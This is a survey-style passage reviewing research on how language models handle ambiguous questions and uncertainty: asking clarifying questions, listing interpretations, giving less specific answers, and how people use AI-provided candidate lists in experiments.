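Research on ambiguous questions began by listing the possible answers. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had systems find every plausible answer to a question and rewrite the question to fit each one. They judged more than half of the questions in a standard collection to be ambiguous. *ASQA* (2022) asked for one long answer covering all the readings, and collected such answers for 6,316 ambiguous questions. A single answer works for facts that fit into a paragraph, but two database queries can't be combined into one. *Asking Clarification Questions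 to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposed asking the user instead, and provided a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions.

The AmbigQA data, which researchers still use, probably overstates how common ambiguity is. For example, it treats "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous because the answer differed in 2014, 2016 and 2017. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question about the "latest" version has only one answer and that adding a year changes the question.

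### Telling ambiguity from ignorance

A clarifying question can't make up for missing knowledge, so the assistant needs a way to tell whether it has several candidate answers because the request is ambiguous or because it doesn't know the answer.

Tang and colleagues distinguish how ambiguous a question is from how much of that ambiguity a particular model can resolve. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows both answers can list them or ask which film the user means. A model that knows only one cannot list both, although the question is just as ambiguous.

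The CircleClar method tests which answers a model can reach. It prompts the model six times to list every plausible answer and groups the results by meaning. For each candidate, the model then writes a clarified question whose only answer would be that candidate, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?" The model answers this question ten times without seeing the candidate, which is kept if it is the most common reply and appears at least six times. The assistant should abstain if no candidates remain, answer if one does, and ask for clarification if several do.

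Tang and colleagues scored the resulting sets from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning that a set contains every valid answer the model can reach and no others. On 100 ambiguous questions they had checked by hand, CircleClar averaged 74 with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 64 for the best alternative. With the stronger GPT-5.5, CircleClar averaged 69 and an adapted older method averaged 78. Asking GPT-5.5 once to list all plausible answers scored 68, so the extra checking may help mainly with weaker models.

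Like other methods based on sampling, CircleClar misses errors that the model repeats consistently. Its rule for a single surviving answer is also questionable. A model with information about only the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson", which is wrong for a user who meant the 1967 film. Adding "in the 2016 film" would let that user see the problem. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that CircleClar leaves out readings that a model can recognize but not answer.

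Clarifying a question helps little if the model can't answer the clarified version. Berant and colleagues made a small model, Gemma 2 9B, ask a clarifying question every time. Its accuracy on ambiguous AmbigQA questions, which it had to answer from memory, rose only from 14 to 16 out of 100. On ambiguous questions from PACIFIC, a set about financial documents that the model could read, its accuracy rose from 52 to 63.

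Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that a model's answers are a poor way to detect ambiguity. A model with little knowledge of a subject may give the same guess for every reading, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different guesses for two wordings of the same reading, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

Their method therefore measures ambiguity without answering the question. A model writes clarified versions of the question, and the method groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. Entropy is zero if there is only one reading and grows as more readings become about equally likely. For example, "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to US, Canadian or Australian money. If the three readings are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If the US reading has a 90% chance and the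 others 5% each, the entropy is 0.57 bits, so the question is less ambiguous in practice.

On three datasets, this method ranked a random ambiguous input above a random clear one 63% of the time on average, compared with 61% for methods that use answers. Guessing would give 50%, so neither approach is reliable enough to decide alone when to ask. The new method's main advantage is that it generated between 4 and 26 times fewer tokens.

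If an assistant ignores the answers when deciding whether to ask, it may ask a question that doesn't help. "What is the tallest building in the world?" has several readings, depending on whether height is measured to the tip or the highest occupied floor, but they may all give the same building. Nahum and colleagues still count this as ambiguity because the difference could matter later in the conversation, but if the answer is the same, asking which reading the user meant wouldn't improve the immediate reply.

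### Models seldom ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models act on the ambiguity they can recognize. They used 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 labeled ambiguous and 425 clear. The ten models were six from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two versions of Claude 3.5, and two of Qwen2.5. In one test the models judged whether each question was ambiguous, and in another they answered it.

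When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models correctly flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 flagged only 15%. But when answering, the models asked for clarification on only 0.2% to 4.9% of ambiguous questions. GPT-4o, for example, flagged 80% of them as ambiguous but asked for clarification on 0.5%. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask less often, and the highest rate fell to 2.4%.

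The gap is real, but the models' judgments were too inaccurate to call "knowing". GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous. The average of each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones was between 51% and 62%, while guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so slightly more on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%). The study had no separate category for replies that answered several readings, so some of the "direct answers" may have been lists.

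These models are old, and newer ones ask more often in some settings. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete instructions for office tasks and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

How often an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, which are programs that manage an agent's tools and context. They took 48 tasks and omitted or made ambiguous each task's goal, background information or constraints. Agents asked about these tasks in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth.

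With full instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. When the goal was missing, they succeeded in 12.5%. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would have risen to 36.6% if every agent that asked had received the full instructions. When the constraints were missing, agents finished 77.5% of tasks but broke at least one intended rule every time, so no run counted as a success. Answering their questions would have raised success to only 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about the missing rules. The test is harsh, since an agent can't easily tell that an unstated rule exists, but the same problem arises when people use real agents.

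Telling a model to ask clarifying questions isn't enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. They trained models with one reward for asking only when a query was ambiguous and another based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer.

### Training a model to list the readings

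Saparina and Lapata train a model to list readings, each paired with its answer. For the film request, it should write "Budget applies to both genres" with one query and "Budget applies only to thrillers" with the other. The training data only has to include the valid answers, so nobody has to write out the readings. This is useful because many datasets already record several answers to a question where annotators disagreed.

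The researchers trained Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small model, with reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each request. In each response, it considers what the user might mean and then gives pairs of readings and answers. A program matches each answer to at most one valid answer. For database queries, a match scores 1 if both queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. For text, the score is the overlap in words.

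The reward for ambiguous requests is recall, the total match score divided by the number of valid answers. For clear requests, it is precision, the total match score divided by the number of answers the model gave.

For the film request, one correct query therefore earns 0.5 and both earn 1. Adding a wrong third query leaves the reward at 1, since recall doesn't penalize extra answers. On a clear request, a single correct answer earns 1, but adding a wrong alternative reduces the reward to 0.5. The model's input doesn't indicate whether a request is ambiguous or clear, so the model has to learn to tell them apart.

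Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, originally had 5,727 clear training examples and 741 ambiguous ones. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until there were three for every clear one. Training on both kinds teaches the model to list readings when a request is ambiguous and discourages it from inventing them when the request is clear.

The trained model's two baselines were the same model given only instructions and a copy trained to imitate reference answers. The tests were Abg-CoQA and two sets of database requests, Ambrosia and AmbiQT. Neither trained model had seen AmbiQT in training. All figures are percentages.

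| Test | Method | Recall, ambiguous | All valid answers found | Precision, ambiguous | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | Instructions only | 62.3 | 45.5 | 42.7 | 40.6 |
| Abg-CoQA | Imitation | 48.1 | 20.3 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| Abg-CoQA | Recall and precision rewards | 78.1 | 61.0 | 53.5 | 40.7 |
| Ambrosia | Instructions only | 22.5 | 3.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 |
| Ambrosia | Imitation | 68.5 | 58.8 | 75.6 | 74.7 |
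| Ambrosia | Recall and precision rewards | 82.4 | 74.1 | 77.5 | 74.7 |
| AmbiQT | Instructions only | 20.5 | 9.3 | 27.2 | – |
| AmbiQT | Imitation | 32.9 | 9.1 | 51.4 | – |
| AmbiQT | Recall and precision rewards | 66.9 | 49.1 | 58.2 | – |

The strongest results are on AmbiQT, where the model trained with rewards found every valid answer for 49% of unfamiliar requests. Training by imitation did no better than instructions alone. Qwen3 235B, a model nearly 60 times larger, found every valid answer for 38% when given only instructions.

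The weak point is clear questions in Abg-CoQA, where precision was 40.7%, almost the same as with instructions alone. The model was still adding many spurious answers, perhaps partly because word overlap is a much less exact reward than comparing database results. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, extra readings are better than silently committing to a wrong one. That is reasonable for a risky command, but someone who asks a clear question and gets several answers has to sort through them and may doubt the correct one.

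In a sample of ambiguous examples, human judges found that the stated reading fit its answer about 90% of the time on Abg-CoQA and 92% on Ambrosia. When the model failed, it sometimes ignored earlier turns of the conversation or gave an uninformative reading such as "The question is ambiguous".

On Abg-CoQA, the listed answers also scored higher on similarity to the reference answers (83) than the answers of an earlier system that asked clarifying questions (75). But the earlier system used an older model, so this doesn't show that listing is better than asking.

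### Adjusting to the cost of asking

A model that always lists readings suits some users and not others. Berant and colleagues trained one model to guess, list or ask depending on penalties stated in its prompt. One copy of Gemma 2 9B played a user who knew the intended reading, and another played the assistant. For each question and pair of penalties, they sampled many conversations and found which sequence of actions had the highest average score across all the readings. The averaging matters because a lucky guess can score well in a single conversation. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence.

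On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the trained model averaged 6.6 points, compared with 1.3 for always guessing and −9.6 for always asking. On PACIFIC, it averaged 54.3, compared with 42.4 for always guessing and 45.5 for always asking. The same model without training, given the penalties and some examples, averaged −34.5 on AmbigQA. It listed several answers in 64% of conversations, even though longer answers lose more points. At the highest penalty of 5 points per word, a 20-word answer loses all the points earned by being correct.

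The trained model asked clarifying questions less often as the penalty for asking rose, and listed several answers less often as the penalty per word rose, including at penalties it hadn't seen in training. It was less reliable on individual requests. When raising the penalty for a question from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was best, the model made the right change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. When raising the penalty per word changed whether listing was best, it made the right change only 9% of the time on AmbigQA and 14% on PACIFIC.

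Stronger models didn't manage this from instructions alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for questions rose, from 24% of conversations with no penalty to 50% at a penalty of 20. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, dropping from 34% to 22%, but it gave lists in more than half of conversations even when the penalty for words was highest. In practice, someone would also have to set the penalties. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring them from users' preferences but leave that for later work.

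### How a clarifying question affects the reader

These calculations treat a question as a small inconvenience that improves the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that it also changes how carefully people read the answer. They gave 180 participants three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or renting an apartment. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The others got an answer immediately, with those preferences filled in at random.

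Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. Each participant saw three answers, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart lock task, for instance, the assistant might respect a participant's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive, even though the brief required installation within a week.

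| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They accepted more correct answers, but also more wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 points without questions and 24 with them, so the questions didn't make people noticeably better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

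Participants who had answered the assistant's questions were less likely to catch mistakes in the parts those questions covered. When the mistake was in one of those parts, 60% accepted the answer, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They pointed out the mistake in 23% and 37% of cases, respectively. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a part of the task as settled once they have discussed it.

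The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting an answer that fit their preferences, because participants who answered questions got both. The participants' decisions also had no real consequences, and every mistake was a broken requirement that they could find by rereading the brief. Factual errors might be even harder to notice. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error.

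Zheng and colleagues didn't test lists or stated assumptions, so it isn't known whether either would keep readers more alert. They recommend that an assistant run extra checks on the parts of an answer that it has asked about. An assistant that has just asked who will install the lock should check the delivery date again before recommending a lock.

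## Giving a less specific answer instead of a list

An assistant can sometimes cover all its candidates with one broader answer. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give the example of a model asked when Albert Einstein was born. Its sampled answers name different days and months, but they all fall in 1879. The answer "1879" covers all 365 possible dates without listing them, and it is more likely to be right than any one date.

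A broad answer can cover the correct one even if the model never produced it. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) describes asking ChatGPT in December 2023 when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. The correct date is December 1, 1958, so "1958" would have been right, while a list of those three dates would have been wrong.

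A less specific answer works when the candidates share a natural category that contains little else, such as three dates in one year or two towns in one county. Appendicitis and a kidney stone have no such category in common. "An acute abdominal problem" also covers gallstones, a blocked bowel and many other conditions. That answer may be enough for the patient, but a doctor deciding which scan to order would learn much less from it than from the two names. The right level of detail therefore depends on what the reader needs to decide.

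### Questions with several correct levels of detail

Psychologists studied this choice in people long before language models. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster described it as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and Dorst and Mandelkern later described guesses the same way. Tests of language models mostly didn't account for this trade-off. They compared each answer with a reference at one level of detail, so "1958" could count as wrong when the reference was a full date.

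Yona and colleagues built a set of 12,452 questions with about three correct answers each, from specific to broad. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A reply counts as accurate if it matches any of them. A separate informativeness score is 1 for the most specific answer and lower for each broader one.

Yona and colleagues also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a way to produce broader answers. It samples several answers and asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them. Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin become "Germany", and answers with nothing meaningful in common become "I don't know". They tested DRAG on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Counting correct but broader answers raised measured accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the model's ordinary answers, which were usually specific even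 when wrong, and by nearly 20 points for DRAG's.

### Training a model to choose the level of detail

DRAG has to sample many answers to every question. Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to choose a suitable level of detail in a single answer. They asked each model when and where famous people were born and died, and sampled 20 answers per question. They then used a program to work out what each answer implied. For example, "March 14, 1879" implies March 1879, the year 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century.

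The training target was the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. Suppose seven answers give March 14, 1879, six give other days that month, five give other months of 1879, and two give 1878. Seven answers support the day, 13 the month and 18 the year, so the target is "1879". If the answers were readable but no value had the support of 16, the target was "I don't know". Ellinger and Groh rewrote the model's own answers to state only the target and fine-tuned the model on them. They did not use the true dates and places to choose these targets. A small share of the training used questions on other subjects, such as who founded a company, with reference answers that the model could tell apart from wrong ones.

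To score dates, they assumed that the person asking starts with a window of 1,000 years. A correct answer that leaves a span of w years earns

log(1000/w) / log(1000 × 365)

which comes to 1.000 for a day, 0.733 for a month, 0.539 for a year, 0.360 for a decade and 0.180 for a century. Places work the same way, with cities in place of days, so a correct country earns 0.505. A wrong answer loses 1 point at any level of detail, and "I don't know" scores 0.

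Under this score, a broad answer has to be more certain than a specific one to be worth giving. A day beats "I don't know" if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, but a year needs 65% and a century 85%. The rule of 16 in 20 doesn't quite fit these thresholds. If a model's agreement were well calibrated, a century with 80% support would average −0.06 points, which is worse than "I don't know". A day with 70% support would average 0.40 and its year, with 90% support, 0.39, yet the rule would choose the year. A high threshold does leave some margin for overconfident models.

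Ellinger and Groh couldn't score replies such as "either A or B", but their formula extends to them. A list of two days would earn 0.946 if it contained the right one. If the year is 95% likely to be right, listing two days has a higher expected score than giving only the year when the list is more than 75% likely to contain the right day. Two strong candidates are therefore worth listing even when they share a year. A model with 20 different dates should give only the year.

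The table compares four ways of answering, in points per 100 questions. The "best fixed level" reduces every answer from the untrained model to the same level of detail, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh chose that level after seeing the test results, which makes it harder to beat.

| Model | Questions | Untrained | Best fixed level | DRAG | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
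| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Places | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

Training helped the three smaller models on both dates and places. They also scored higher than with the best fixed level of detail, though the difference could be distinguished from chance only for Ministral on dates and for LFM and Qwen on places. For Gemma, the largest model, cutting every date to the year worked better than training. Much of the benefit evidently comes from dropping details that the model gets wrong, since cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised their accuracy from 38% to 75% without any training.

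The results also depend on the penalty for errors. When Ellinger and Groh rescored the same answers with 0 for a wrong answer instead of −1, the trained models scored lower than the untrained ones on places in all four cases. Ministral's score fell from 43.9 to 11.1. The smaller models' gains on places under the −1 penalty therefore came from making fewer errors, while they gave less correct information overall. On dates, three models still gained from training, but Qwen's score fell slightly.

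A separate experiment with LFM removed the "I don't know" examples from training. Accuracy on dates rose from 64% to 79%, but the score fell from 8.3 to 1.4 points per 100 questions, because the model gave more wrong answers and its correct answers were broader.

Training on agreement also preserves any error that the model makes consistently. All 20 of Gemma's answers put the birth of the chemist Harold Urey in 1898, so training changed its answer from "January 29, 1898" to "1898". Urey was born in 1893, so the vaguer answer looks more careful but is still wrong. Gemma's samples rarely disagreed enough to call for abstaining, and only 2% of its training targets on famous people were "I don't know", compared with 22% for LFM. This may be why training harmed Gemma on unfamiliar kinds of question, such as who wrote a book or owns a building. The share of these questions it abstained on fell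 from 51% to 3%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 24% to 61%.

### Weakening a claim until it is likely enough to be true

Most answers lack the ready-made levels of detail that dates and places have. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme have a language model write the broader answers. They draw 100 answers to a question and group them by meaning. Starting with the largest group, they add others in steps to form larger and larger sets. For each set, a language model writes one claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it.

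If an assistant's sampled answers to "Which US city is the largest?" include New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, it might combine the first two into "a coastal city". But a less specific answer can be worse than a list. Here, "New York or Los Angeles" is about as short and tells the reader far more, because "a coastal city" could also mean Miami or Seattle.

Jiang and colleagues' sets don't always contain the most probable answers. They add the answers most similar to those already included, because a scattered set is hard to describe in one phrase. If the top answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, they would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. But the question is ambiguous, because the UK voted to leave in 2016 and left in 2020. Listing both years and what happened in each would serve the reader better than any broader date.

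The remaining step is to decide how far to weaken the claims. Jiang and colleagues use questions with known answers to choose what share of the samples a claim must cover, testing the candidate thresholds much as Quach and colleagues do for lists. This gives a similar statistical guarantee on the error rate. In one example, a model was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born. Its first answer, Kiev, was wrong, and so was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", but "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right.

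They tested the method with Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and used GPT-4o to write the broader claims. On SimpleQA, the weakened answers were right more often than GPT-4o's own specific answers, which were right 38% of the time. This is weak evidence of which model knows more, since a vague answer is easier to get right. A more relevant comparison is with abstaining when confidence is low. At matched settings, weakening produced a much higher share of correct answers on SimpleQA, and it gave some answer to every question. Answers became steadily less informative as the required share of samples rose. Just telling Llama to be less specific gave much poorer control and often produced answers with little information.

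Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama on about 3,800 of these rewrites, so that it could weaken a claim directly to a requested level of confidence. This made claims in biographies more accurate, with larger changes at higher levels of confidence.

### Broadening part of a long answer

A long reply may need different levels of detail in different places. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split a reply into single claims and have the model write progressively less specific versions of each doubtful one. The method keeps the most specific version that the model is confident enough in, then joins the claims back together. Across five models and two sets of questions, the average error rate at a given amount of retained information was 10% to 36% lower than with deleting doubtful claims.

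Broadening doubtful claims can be only slightly better than deleting them when the original reply is already accurate. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4. The share of claims with supporting evidence rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and the replies kept 94% of their detail, counting a broadened claim as 0.6 of the original. Deleting doubtful claims gave 98.8% support and kept 92% of the detail, while withholding whole replies kept only 63%.

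Readers may not want to give up detail for accuracy if the model is good. Goren and colleagues had another language model judge 100 pairs of replies for usefulness without knowing which was which. It preferred the less specific reply in 58 pairs and the original in 21. But among the 20 pairs from GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, it preferred the original in 12 and the less specific reply in only three, often because both were about equally accurate and the original contained more information.

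### Useful and empty answers

Any claim becomes true if it is vague enough, so accuracy alone rewards empty answers. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could produce it from the question with the name blanked out. "Earth" is a trivial answer to "Where was [X] born?", and "an author" is a trivial answer to "Who wrote [X]?". Goren and colleagues express the same idea as a number:

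1 − log(people who fit the claim) / log(all people)

Using counts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, "born in London" scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28 and "is a person" 0.

Ellinger and Groh compared their trained models' answers with empty ones such as "was written by an author". On unfamiliar kinds of question, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 20% to 53%. But the share of its answers that were both correct and more specific than the empty ones rose only from 20% to 33%, so more than a third of the trained model's correct answers gave the reader no new information. The same training changed LFM's answer about who wrote the poem *Henriade* from Jean Racine, which was wrong, to "was written by a French author". The poem is by Voltaire, so the new answer was correct, and it was still useful because it narrowed the possibilities.

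The guarantee from conformal linguistic calibration doesn't rule out uninformative answers, because its test of correctness counts "Somebody wrote it" as a correct answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. At the highest confidence level shown, the trained rewriter changed a claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played ten one-day internationals to say that the number was "a positive integer". Goren and colleagues show a similar failure with advice. When asked why a friend had stopped replying after an argument, a model with a strict threshold answered that the friend "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state".

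A score above zero doesn't prove the model knows anything. As Yona and colleagues point out, a model could guess "Russia" as someone's birthplace from a Russian-sounding name, and the person asking could have made the same guess. A better measure would account for what the reader already knows. "The nineteenth century" narrows Einstein's birth date for someone who has never heard of him, but not for someone who knows he was 26 when he published special relativity in 1905.

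People face the same problem when they know too little to be both confident and informative. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave a more precise answer than their confidence justified, apparently to avoid being uninformative. The option to answer "don't know" let them avoid both. An assistant should also say it doesn't know when the only answer it can support is uninformative.

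## Experiments in which people choose from an AI system's shortlist

A reader can use a broad answer such as "1879" directly, but has to choose from a candidate set. If a list contains the right answer 95% of the time and the reader picks it out in 80% of those cases, the reader is right 76% of the time. If a shorter list contains the right answer only 90% of the time but the reader picks it out in 90% of those cases, the reader is right 81% of the time. Most experiments measuring how well people choose have used simple labeling tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, with lists built by a conformal method, which produces longer lists when the model is less certain.

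### Lists compared with single answers and fixed-length lists

In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) showed 30 people 18 photographs from a dataset with 100 possible labels. Half the participants saw the model's best guess for each photograph, and the other half saw a conformal set with a coverage target of 90%. Both groups labeled 76% of the photographs correctly, but the people with sets rated the help as more useful (6.9 out of 10, compared with 5.4) and trusted the model more (8.0, compared with 5.9).

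The choice of photographs favored the sets, because for six of the 18 the best guess was wrong but the set contained the right label. Accuracy still didn't rise, but with only 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points. The extra trust isn't necessarily good, because on the easiest photographs people with sets were more confident than people with single answers but no more accurate.

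Babbar and colleagues also found that conformal sets could be very long. One method gave more than 15 labels for a fifth of the photographs. They proposed leaving some photographs entirely to the person, which shortens the lists for the rest. They reported that this made people more accurate than showing a list every time.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list included the correct answer about equally often, and the researchers told participants how often. The conformal sets contained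 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average.

People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three-answer lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given three-answer lists. Three-answer lists were clearly better than no help on two of the tasks, but not on the photograph task.

The lists didn't reliably save time. On the task with names, people with conformal sets were faster than both other groups. On the other two tasks, the differences in speed could have been due to chance, and people without help were the fastest on the emotion task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that reading a list takes effort, which can cancel out the time it saves.

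The trial had no group that saw only one answer. This matters because the model's best guess was more accurate than the people with lists on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task it was right 67.2% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by always accepting it. They couldn't, because the lists didn't show which answer the model rated most likely.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared shortlists with a single answer. In the experiment, 600 people each labeled 16 photographs and could choose from 1,000 labels. One group had no help, one saw the model's best guess with its probability, one saw the ten most likely labels with their probabilities, and one saw a conformal set without probabilities. Twelve photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost effects, which made them unlike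 the ones used to train and calibrate the model. The researchers classed a photograph as hard if the model gave the right label a low probability.

The table gives the percentage of correct labels for some of the groups of photographs.

| Photographs | Average size of conformal set | No help | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, undistorted, smaller sets | 8 | – | 56 | 65 | 74 |
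| Easy, distorted | 5 to 28 | – | 90 | 86 | 80 |
| Hard, distorted, smaller sets | 30 | 24 | 17 | 36 | 45 |
| Hard, distorted, larger sets | 91 | 52 | 41 | 30 | 51 |

Over the whole experiment, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with a conformal set. The type of help made little difference on average, but people did worse with conformal sets than with single answers on easy distorted photographs, and much better on some of the hard ones.

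### Why the results differ

The studies differed in what they compared conformal sets with. Cresswell and colleagues compared two kinds of list with about the same coverage, so the higher accuracy must have come from the length of the lists. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, coverage differed as well as length. For the hard distorted photographs with smaller sets, the conformal set contained the right label 90% of the time and the ten-answer list contained it 60% of the time, while the single answer was never right. The conformal sets probably helped there mainly because they included the right label more often.

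That coverage was partly luck, because the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to photographs that differ from those used for calibration. The sets kept their coverage by growing much larger. Conformal sets don't always do this, as the kidney disease models discussed earlier showed.

How hard a photograph is for the person matters, as well as how hard it is for the model. In the last row of the table, people without help were right 52% of the time, although the model's best guess was right for only one photograph in ten. Showing them a set of 91 labels didn't improve their accuracy, and showing them ten mostly wrong answers reduced it to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing nothing may be better in such cases.

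The length of a list affects how often people find the right answer in it. On hard undistorted photographs, nine in ten sets contained the right label, for both small and large sets. People were right 74% of the time with sets of about eight labels and 53% with sets of about 51. If only the final choice counts, a list of s answers that contains the right one is worth g(s) points, where g(s) is roughly at most 0.82 for eight labels (0.74/0.90) and 0.59 for 51. Both values are much higher than the 1/s of discounted accuracy, because people weren't choosing at random. But each figure comes from only ten photographs, and the photographs with longer sets may also have been harder for people.

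Readers can also use the length of a list to judge how certain the model is. A conformal set with one answer suggests that the model found the question easy, while a list that always has three answers doesn't give this information. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, conformal sets were both shorter on average and more informative about certainty, so the trial can't separate the effects of length and informativeness. In a follow-up on the emotion task, they increased the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 answers, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. For any given set size, people were about equally accurate in both versions, but the longer version had fewer single-answer sets, on which people were most accurate.

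Conformal sets also helped people more when the model was better. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the photograph task with a weaker model, which was right 61% of the time instead of 83%. Accuracy fell much more for people with conformal sets than for people with three-answer lists, because the stronger model's conformal sets more often contained only one answer, while the lists always had three. Similarly, if an assistant always offered three candidates, its users would miss much of the benefit of a better model.

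It's less clear whether people value conformal sets. Zhang and colleagues asked participants what they would pay for the same help in another round. The averages were $1.70 for one answer, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for a conformal set. These amounts don't fit well with the higher ratings that Babbar and colleagues found.

### Requiring people to choose from the list

Participants in these experiments could give an answer that wasn't on the shortlist. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people do better without that option. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. In the strict version, people had to choose from the shortlist, while in the lenient version they could also select "Other" and name a different category. People without help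 were right 76% of the time, and the model was right 85%.

The strict version gave higher accuracy at every useful coverage level. In the lenient version, people seldom found the right answer when the set left it out, and they more often got the answer wrong when the set contained it. This explains the result only in part, because some of those mistakes were probably wrong choices from within the set, which the strict version can't prevent.

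When a set contained the right category, people were more likely to choose it from a smaller set, except on the easiest photographs, where they were almost always right. The coverage level that gives the highest final accuracy may therefore be well below the usual 95%. A designer could find it by trying every possible threshold on real users, which would mean comparing 120 thresholds for the 120 calibration photographs in this study.

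Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce the testing needed by assuming that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that contained it. It follows that someone who picks wrongly from a short list containing the right answer would also fail with a longer one. Each reply therefore gives information about many thresholds, and one round of testing takes about seven replies instead of 120. Researchers can't check the assumption directly, because a person who has already seen a photograph can't judge it afresh with a different list. But when the researchers scrambled their data to violate the assumption, one version of the method still found a threshold with accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

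### The best list for a particular person

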